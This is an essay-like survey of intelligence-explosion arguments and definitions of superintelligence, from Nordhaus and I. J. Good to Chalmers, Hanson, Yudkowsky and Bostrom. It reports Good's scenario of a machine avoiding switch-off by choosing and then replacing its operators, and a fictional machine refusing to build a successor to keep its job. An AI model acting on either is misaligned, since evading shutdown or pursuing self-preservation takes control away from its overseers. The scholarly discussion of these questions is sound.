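The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He circulated his paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth accelerates sharply because of improvements in computing and AI.

Nordhaus's argument depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If it is a good substitute, people will buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of the economy will rise, and the economy's growth rate will come to resemble that of computing. If it is a poor substitute, its share will shrink as its price falls, as happened with food. Nordhaus could therefore look for signs of a coming singularity by measuring whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether capital was taking a rising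 share of national income at the expense of wages, and whether information technology made up a rising share of capital.

Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that, by his extrapolation, the singularity was about a century or more away.

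The tests are well designed to detect a singularity that arrives gradually as cheaper computers spread. They would give much less warning of one that depends on finishing the automation of work. In the example with 100 tasks, output grows at an ordinary 2 percent a year as long as machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and it jumps only if they suddenly take over the rest. Productivity growth would therefore look normal the year before the jump. Nordhaus's data also come from a period when computers did little research, so they cannot show what happens when machines do most of it.

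That reply is limited too, because machines that will one day do every job are likely to do many jobs first, and this would probably show up in wages, profits and investment. Statistical agencies regularly publish all of Nordhaus's measures, so economists can repeat the tests as automation spreads. A sustained rise in productivity growth, along with a fast fall in workers' share of income, would be much better evidence of an approaching singularity than any curve fitted to ancient population figures.

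## The intelligence explosion: Good's argument and its premises

I. J. Good's argument requires only that machines can design machines, whereas in the economists' models output explodes only when machines can do nearly every kind of work. Good took fourteen years to develop the version that is usually quoted, and he later changed his mind about its consequences.

### How Good reached the idea

Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good and Alan Turing talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players while breaking codes at Bletchley Park. In a 1951 review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold from man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

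John von Neumann had come close to this idea in his December 1949 lectures, quoted in the chronology *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above that level the process "can become explosive", with each machine building others more complex and more capable than itself.

Good first used the word "explosion" in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that could learn to tell shapes apart. Near the end, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might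 be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

Good expected little warning, because he thought an artificial brain would probably not be very useful until it was near some critical size, and that soon afterwards there would be many excellent ones. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

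In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that the hardest step would be the first one, building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that human forms existed for only about a million of those years. A machine baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but a machine baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary one. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good hoped that a single machine would eventually exist under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would decide to merge.

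Good also considered a reason to doubt the whole idea, which was that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize. This would explain why people are not cleverer, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make people top-heavy. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no low ceiling, but if there was one, he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses.

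### The paper behind the famous paragraph

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that made the idea famous, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Two pages later, Good argues that a machine able to surpass people at everything could also surpass them at designing machines. Such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. It is harder to meet than it sounds, because a machine that truthfully explained how to control it would already be cooperating, and people who did not know whether it was docile could not safely rely on its answer.

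Most of the paper's fifty-odd pages are about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, so he wanted to know how real neurons store memories and meanings. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that become active together. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, and supposed that many assemblies share them. In his theory, each subassembly roughly registers the probability that a property is present, and different subassemblies can activate the same assembly. This would explain how a person can recognize a cow from its outline one day and from its horns and colour the next.

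On this theory, recall works much like a search in a library catalogue. Each clue makes some memories more probable and others less, and one memory calls up another if their assemblies share subassemblies. Good also guessed that the brain replays the day's most interesting sequences during sleep to consolidate them.

Good explained meaning as a form of economy. If a person could express each idea in a hundred different sentences, and the brain stored the sentences instead of the idea, it would need a hundred times as many entries. Linking two ideas would mean linking each of a hundred sentences to each of another hundred, which takes 10,000 links instead of one. He thought that a neural network could learn meanings from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so engineers would not have to solve every problem about meaning first.

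Good also made an economic argument. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this.

To value an ultraintelligent machine, Good started with another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds. He put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. At ten dollars each, that would buy 28 million artificial neurons, while by Good's figures the human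 cortex has about five billion.

Good changed his estimate of when the machine would be built several times. In 1958 he guessed twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would be built within the twentieth century. He predicted the method much better than the date. As he expected, today's leading systems are large neural networks that handle ordinary language fluently and learn partly from reward, but they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he thought might connect the neurons.

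### From survival to extinction

By 1970 Good was paying more attention to control. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he explained why people could not count on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend older men who were not worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the dangers and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he suggested that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine before they had solved the philosophical problems of ethics, and then ask it to solve them. That plan, like the argument in his 1965 paper, depends on the machine being docile.

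In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biographical note. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept. Writing in the third person, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

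Good still accepted the argument for an explosion, but he had changed his estimate of the chance that people would build a docile machine, or hold back until they could. He had already mentioned extermination in 1958, and the 1965 paper left open whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

### Chalmers's three steps

Good called the explosion unquestionable. The philosopher David Chalmers thought that people should question it, and in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) he separated the argument into steps that a critic could reject one at a time. He defined three levels:

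- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

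It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the second reason. Even if intelligence evolved on very few planets, any beings able to ask about it would live on one of them. Chalmers came to rely mainly on the first reason. In 2010 he said he would be surprised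 to see human-level AI within thirty years. Machines have since taken on so much skilled intellectual work that the later steps of the argument are now more interesting to dispute.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method used to make the AI can be improved. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot make their children geniuses by reproducing better. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, however, and Chalmers expected someone to find an improvable method even if a copied brain came first.

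### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers based the last step on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the best human designers have an intelligence of 1, and the best machine they can build has 1.1, that machine is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. The best machine it can design must then be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best they can design, so it has an intelligence of at least 1.21. The next has at least 1.33, and so on.

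The thesis does not guarantee that an intelligence explosion would start, because people must first be able to build a machine more intelligent than themselves. If the best machine they could build had an intelligence of only 0.9, where human intelligence is 1, its own best design would reach at most 0.81, and each later machine would be less intelligent than the one before.

Chalmers also considered gains that halve with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5. The table compares this with a constant gain and with a slower decline, where the gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number. In each case, the human designers' intelligence is set at 1.

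| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

With constant gains, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. With gains that halve, it never rises more than about 21 percent above the human level. In the last column, intelligence has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double. Critics of the explosion argument therefore don't have to prove that intelligence has a ceiling, because steadily shrinking gains can be enough to prevent an explosion.

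The table doesn't show dates, which depend on how long each generation takes. If each generation takes a year, constant gains produce ordinary exponential growth and a hundredfold rise in 49 years. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Constant gains then reach infinity after four years, at least mathematically, but halving gains still level off at 21 percent.

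Speed alone can still matter. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being might think no more deeply than the physicists who built the atomic bomb, but people would find it very hard to compete with.

### Is there one thing that grows?

A person can be a brilliant programmer and a poor judge of character, and it isn't obvious that a single number can rank the two abilities, let alone rank people against machines. Chalmers answered this objection by restating the argument without the concept of intelligence. His version needs a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. It also needs a second capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The two must be linked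 so that a high enough level of G comes with any given level of H, which means that if G explodes, H does too.

This answers the objection but makes the conclusion depend on which capacities correlate. Better programmers may well build better scientific reasoners, but it is much less clear that they would build wiser systems. Chalmers accepted that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. He added that the link can be indirect. For example, a system may be good at designing happy systems without being happy itself.

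### When each design is harder than the last

Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. But he expected that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably bring breakthroughs that led to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He gave the example of Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers put Turing's design ability only a little above average.

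Thorstad has two good criticisms of this example. First, it comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design intelligent systems, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

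Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

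The figures for chips are less discouraging if the designers are machines, as in Good's scenario, because machine designers could improve along with the chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. Human designers did not improve with their chips, but if they had improved even a small fraction as much, they could easily have coped with work that was eighteen times harder.

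Thorstad answers that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. This evidence is important, but its meaning depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the player's odds of winning. Chalmers conceded that his own argument may likewise succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure. Whether better machines find it easier to design their successors has to be settled by measuring the returns to AI research, not by choosing a scale.

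At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because human brains can learn only so much. Engineers can enlarge or redesign a machine's brain, which may be enough to save Good's argument. But the two arguments have the same form, so that form alone can't make either one convincing.

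### Minds need a world

In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and that a brain on its own can do very little. None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed a mind greater than their own. Inventions come gradually from civilization as a whole. Chollet added that science has kept up a roughly steady pace only by using ever more people and money.

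Chalmers had already replied to critics who thought that AI would lack a body or a culture. He wrote that engineers could give a machine a body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This is a good answer to the objection about culture, especially now that language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Chollet's observation about lone geniuses also has less force against machines that people can copy, because a million cooperating AI systems would be more like a civilization than like one person.

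The environment could still limit the pace. A machine that needs a new chip factory must wait while someone builds it, and one that needs an experiment must wait for the result. Thorstad calls these bottlenecks, and they limit research just as the tasks that only people can do limit output in the economists' models. If bottlenecks make up a tenth of the work, AI research can become at most ten times as fast, which would still be a dramatic change.

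### How much evidence is enough?

Thorstad's more general complaint is that rapid growth across many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have offered only ordinary evidence. His main example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where the speed at which intelligence rises equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Suppose that the system does the work itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

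- If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I². The growth exponent p is 2, and I becomes infinite at a definite date.
- If recalcitrance rises as the square root of I, p is only 0.5, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

To support the second case, Bostrom assumed that computers had been doubling in capability every eighteen months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that effort rose enormously and that capability did not double along with the hardware. The historical record clearly supports his first point, so it is not evidence for a model in which improvement keeps getting easier.

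Chalmers's conclusion is more modest. He allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, and constant gains of 10 percent per generation would be enough without hyperbolic growth, so it is fairer to demand extraordinary evidence for an explosion that takes days than for one that takes decades. But even the slower version needs the proportionality thesis to hold for dozens of generations in a row, and nobody has observed a long series of machines that designed their successors without human help. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the thesis, since he thought the whole case might largely depend on it.

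Chalmers nevertheless considered a lack of motivation the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor would not be in its interests. Good had come across this problem in a science-fiction story, where a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to stop the development. They agreed that it would not, because stopping would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

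### One machine or a whole economy

Good wrote as if one machine could set off the explosion. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and to spread through the economy.

In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), Hanson asked readers to imagine, as venture capitalists, a company that has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep them to itself until it can take over the world. He granted that tools do form such cycles, and that a lucky set can set off a "storm" of mutual improvement. But these storms usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*,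 he wrote that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas but speeds up as a larger economy explores more possibilities. A secretive company would use up its easy ideas like anyone else, with far fewer people to look for new ones.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that people could reinvest the gains from farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge human brains or speed up neurons. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own thinking with more and faster hardware and better algorithms. He therefore expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in economic history.

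He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, to explain what is at stake. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's team raised it to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction grew that slowly only because about six in a thousand neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 with no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

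The same tiny gain can thus be manageable or disastrous, depending on how long each generation takes. Yudkowsky thought AI might be able to build on its gains promptly, by rewriting its software or buying computing time, without waiting for new chip factories. If he is right, one project could get far ahead before others caught up. But if most improvements need new chips, energy and experiments, each round has to wait for the rest of the economy, as Hanson expected.

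Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted a world economy with a doubling time of between a month and a year. In Yudkowsky's terms, that is an economic speed-up, but an intelligence explosion also requires minds smarter than any human that design still smarter ones.

### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky looked to the fossil record for evidence about the returns to greater intelligence. If each improvement in intelligence were far harder to find than the last, each step towards modern humans should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. By the usual dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took roughly two million years. Yet the second step led to a species that built cities and went to the Moon.

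This counts against the view that intelligence had already run into steeply diminishing returns before modern humans appeared. It is much weaker evidence about returns above the human level, where Good's argument needs the gains to continue. The sample is also biased, since only the descendants of a line that kept getting cleverer are in a position to study it. And because natural selection had no designer who improved along the way, the fossils provide some evidence of how hard it was to find better brains, but not of how much better each new designer would be at finding the next.

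## What counts as a superintelligence

People who expect an intelligence explosion expect it to end in superintelligence, so the definition of superintelligence matters. Chalmers required a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but nobody knows how to measure such a distance. Nick Bostrom's definitions are the best known, and they are more practical than the word's earlier religious meaning.

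### From God to machines

Brigitte Nerlich (2024) traced the word "superintelligence" through the Oxford English Dictionary in *Superintelligence: From the divine to the digital and back again*. In 1822 it referred to God, in the phrase "Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 it could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and by about 1876 it had its modern sense of unusually great intellectual power. It did not yet suggest a machine. A writer in 1916 used it to mock the Germans' high opinion of themselves.

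The earliest use of "superintelligence" that Nerlich found in a database of English-language news is from 1977, in a review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, about a newsman who controls world events with the help of a self-aware AI. I. J. Good had earlier written of an "ultraintelligent machine". "Superintelligence" stayed rare in books until about 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, and then spread quickly. Nerlich thinks the word's meaning is now drifting back towards the divine, and quotes a description of artificial superintelligence as an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being".

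### Bostrom's definitions

In a paper dated December 1997, Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom, social skills and scientific creativity. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. By August 1998, Bostrom had added, in a list of questions and answers, that the definition left open whether the intellect was conscious. The revised paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences.

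Bostrom later changed the wording several times. The table includes his 2009 answer to a question for the website Edge and two definitions from his 2014 book, one that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes and one that the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture.

| Year | Compared with | Range of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The best human brains | "practically every field" |
| 2009 | The best human brains | "every significant cognitive domain" |
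| 2014, first wording | Humans | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| 2014, second wording | The best current human minds | "many very general cognitive domains" |

The second wording of 2014 is weaker than the others, since a system could excel in many general domains and still do badly in several others. Bostrom also dropped wisdom, one of the three abilities he named in 1998. In a passage from the book on organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's* page, he writes that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser, and he describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". On this view, a superintelligence could be foolish about what matters most, as Stapledon's Great Brains were.

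In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies, saying that they are not intellects. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he allowed that many smaller intellects could together form a superintelligence.

### Speed, organization and quality

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does but much faster, which Vinge had called weak superhumanity. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

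A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggests a team of geniuses on Einstein's level as an example in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015). Such a group can improve by adding members or by organizing them better.

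*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, defines collective intelligence as a group result better than the best that any member could achieve alone. Having many agents is not enough, because even a million agents remain separate if they never read one another's work. This definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a group can outdo its best member without outdoing every other system in existence.

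A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of the forum's entry *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom compares this to the difference between people and other animals. An ape cannot follow a proof in geometry, however much time it has. Koch illustrates quality with the difference between Einstein and a person with an intellectual disability, but Bostrom has a larger gap in mind. He thinks the minds of a dull and a clever person are almost indistinguishable compared with the range of possible minds.

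### A million fast mathematicians

A million ordinary mathematicians, each thinking a million times faster than usual, might still be unable to do everything that one better mind could. They would be formidable at any problem they could split into parts or attack by trying many approaches. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key idea in a year of thought, together they would have a 63 percent chance, and at their speed a year of thought would take about half a minute. But if the idea required holding more in mind at once than any of them could manage, they might have no chance of finding it, however many they were and however fast they thought.

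The search for a proof illustrates how much the quality of a mind can matter. Bostrom considers a search in which each line of a proof could be any of five possibilities. A five-line proof has 3,125 candidates, but a fifty-line proof has about 9 × 10^34. A million mathematicians, each checking a million candidates a second, would need almost three quadrillion years to check them all. At the same total speed, a mind whose better judgement narrowed the choice at each line from five possibilities to two would finish in about nineteen minutes.

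Ordinary mathematicians have some sense of which steps are promising, so they don't search blindly, and they can write down partial results for others to use. But the example still shows why a modest improvement in judgement can help more than an enormous increase in speed.

Bostrom answers that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but can eventually do the same things indirectly, because each could build the others. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), notes for a reading group on the book, explains the distinction. The fast mathematicians might fail to find a proof themselves but succeed in designing a mind that finds it. This assumes they can design a better mind, which is plausible, since evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. But it could take them a very long time, and a rival who already had the better mind would be ahead until then.

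Grace suggests that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, by doing the parts one after another without needing to communicate. In her example, someone ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. An exception is a group whose members know different things or approach a problem differently, though a single fast mind could learn to vary its approach.

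In a comment on the notes, Phil Goetz offered some evidence that adding more ordinary minds produces few extra advances. From four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way science is organized, while other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. A well-organized group could achieve far more than science does now if Goetz is right, but if the others are right, even a better mind would find discoveries harder to make than Newton did.

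A mind's quality can't always make up for a lack of speed or numbers. A million mediocre minds could answer a million telephone calls at once, which one brilliant mind working at human speed couldn't do.

### A company, a chess program and a perfect predictor

Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can. Bostrom excluded them from the category of superintelligence in 1998 because they are not intellects and because they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

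Having a spokesperson doesn't help a company much, as Grace's example of the retailer Target suggests. When someone steals chewing gum, an employee can react as fast as any other person, but without any extra thinking by the company. The company's greater intelligence went into hiring the employee and setting up the procedures, perhaps months earlier. A spokesperson likewise answers an unexpected question with only one person's intelligence.

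Companies do not meet the 2014 definition of a collective superintelligence because they are among the "current" systems that a superintelligence has to outstrip. Whether something qualifies therefore depends on the date. Modern science might well qualify when compared with a band of hunters 50,000 years ago.

A chess program that can beat every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. Wilks points out that the definition mentions many domains precisely because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones. A bundle of narrow programs would count if it covered virtually every domain and another program sent each problem to the right specialist, because Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligence works inside. The difficulty would be handling problems that belong to several specialities or to none.

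Whether a perfect predictor with no goals counts as a superintelligence depends on what intelligence means. In his review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage describes Bostrom's notion of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals. By that definition, the predictor has no intelligence because it has no goals to achieve. If intelligence is instead measured by cognitive performance, the predictor might have a great deal. For example, if asked what a leading mathematician would write after ten years of work on a problem, it could produce the proof immediately.

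The predictor would still need someone to ask useful questions. It could predict whether an engine would work, but an engineer would have to propose the engine. A simple program could supply some of the questions by listing possible actions, requesting a prediction for each, and choosing the one predicted to make the most money. Together, the predictor and the program would pursue a goal very effectively, although neither would do so alone. It therefore seems better to apply the definition to the whole system, including the source of the questions.

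### The uneven systems of late 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 are the hardest case, because they are much better at some things than at others. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and its AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the code and confirmed that the steps were valid.

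According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he saw a chance of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion towards the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a mathematician and an AI system can do together than of what the system can do alone.

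Explaining the proof went much worse. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at twenty pages a day would take 34 years. Mathematicians can usually explain the proofs they find, but none has had to explain one of 17 million lines. Chatbots had some stranger lapses in 2024, when those that could solve difficult competition problems often miscounted the letters in a common word.

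*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other achievements, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system's kernel. In most of these cases, a computer can test whether the answer is right. Bostrom's 1998 definition also includes general wisdom and social skills, which have no such test. Proving even the most famous theorem is evidence of ability in only one field, so it can't show that a system has surpassed the best people in practically every field.

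"Virtually all" is also hard to apply to such uneven abilities, because the answer depends on how one divides up the domains. Suppose a system outdoes everyone in eight out of ten domains, or 80 percent, and one of the eight is mathematics. If one counts twenty branches of mathematics separately, the same abilities put the system ahead in 27 out of 29 domains, or 93 percent.

Some gaps in a system's abilities matter more than others. A system that was very bad at comforting a child could still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing machines.

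### One scale or many

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) criticizes Bostrom for using "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single quantity that can rise or fall, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor argues that human abilities are too varied to reduce to one number. Robin Hanson made a similar point in 2014, in a passage Brundage quotes. He argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it".

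The definition of superintelligence can work without a single scale. Suppose the best human scores are 5 in mathematics and 5 in persuasion. A machine that scores 9 and 7 is ahead in both, whatever weight each ability gets, and would stay ahead if all the mathematics scores were replaced with their squares or logarithms. But to rank a machine that scores 20 and 3 against people, someone has to decide how much mathematical ability makes up for a lack of persuasiveness.

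This reply works perfectly only for a machine that is better at everything. "Greatly exceeds" requires a way to measure distance within each domain, and squaring scores or taking their logarithms changes that distance. "Virtually all" requires deciding which exceptions are acceptable. The machine also has to do more than outperform any one person. It has to beat the best person in each field, and nobody is the best in the world at both mathematics and persuasion.

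Fodor's objection is a more serious problem for growth equations, which need a quantity that grows. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI system could improve several abilities at once. That is possible, but a theorist would then have to give each ability its own growth rate and say how progress in one affected the others.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), whose title refers to a ranking of civilizations by their energy use, avoids a single scale by comparing a machine with teams of experts in each family of tasks separately. The machine's margin in a family is

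m = (q_A − q_H)/σ

where q_A is the machine's average score, q_H is the experts' average score and σ is the statistical uncertainty in the difference. A margin of 2 or more might count as a win, and a superintelligence must win in every family.

This is precise, but it tests whether the machine's lead is real, not how large it is. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If the difference between machine and experts typically varies by 10 points from task to task, the machine needs an average lead of 2 points in a family of 100 tasks, but only 0.2 points in a family of 10,000. A machine barely better than the experts could therefore pass a long enough test. The scale also requires self-improvement that keeps speeding up. A machine that never improved would fail even if it were far better than everyone at everything, though Bostrom would call it a superintelligence.

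Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind informally describe artificial superintelligence as "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". Their description compares machines with the kind of organizations that Bostrom did not count as superintelligences in 1998. This standard is much higher than outperforming the best individual, since no single engineer could design every part of an airliner, and a machine slightly better than the best engineer probably couldn't either. The standard is also likely to rise as AI improves, because large organizations now use AI systems in their work, unless the comparison is limited to people working without them.

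## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Growth equations need a quantity that grows, and the usual definitions of superintelligence don't include one. Some theorists have tried to derive it from the mathematics of computation instead of a list of human abilities. They started with prediction, added action, and then averaged an agent's success over every problem that a computer program can generate, which gives a single number between 0 and 1.

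### Predicting what comes next

Ray Solomonoff was one of the ten or so people at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe his discussion there with John McCarthy. McCarthy thought every mathematical problem came down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence will continue is a different kind of problem. McCarthy wondered whether, if someone found a machine that had produced the start of the sequence, they could reasonably trust its next output.

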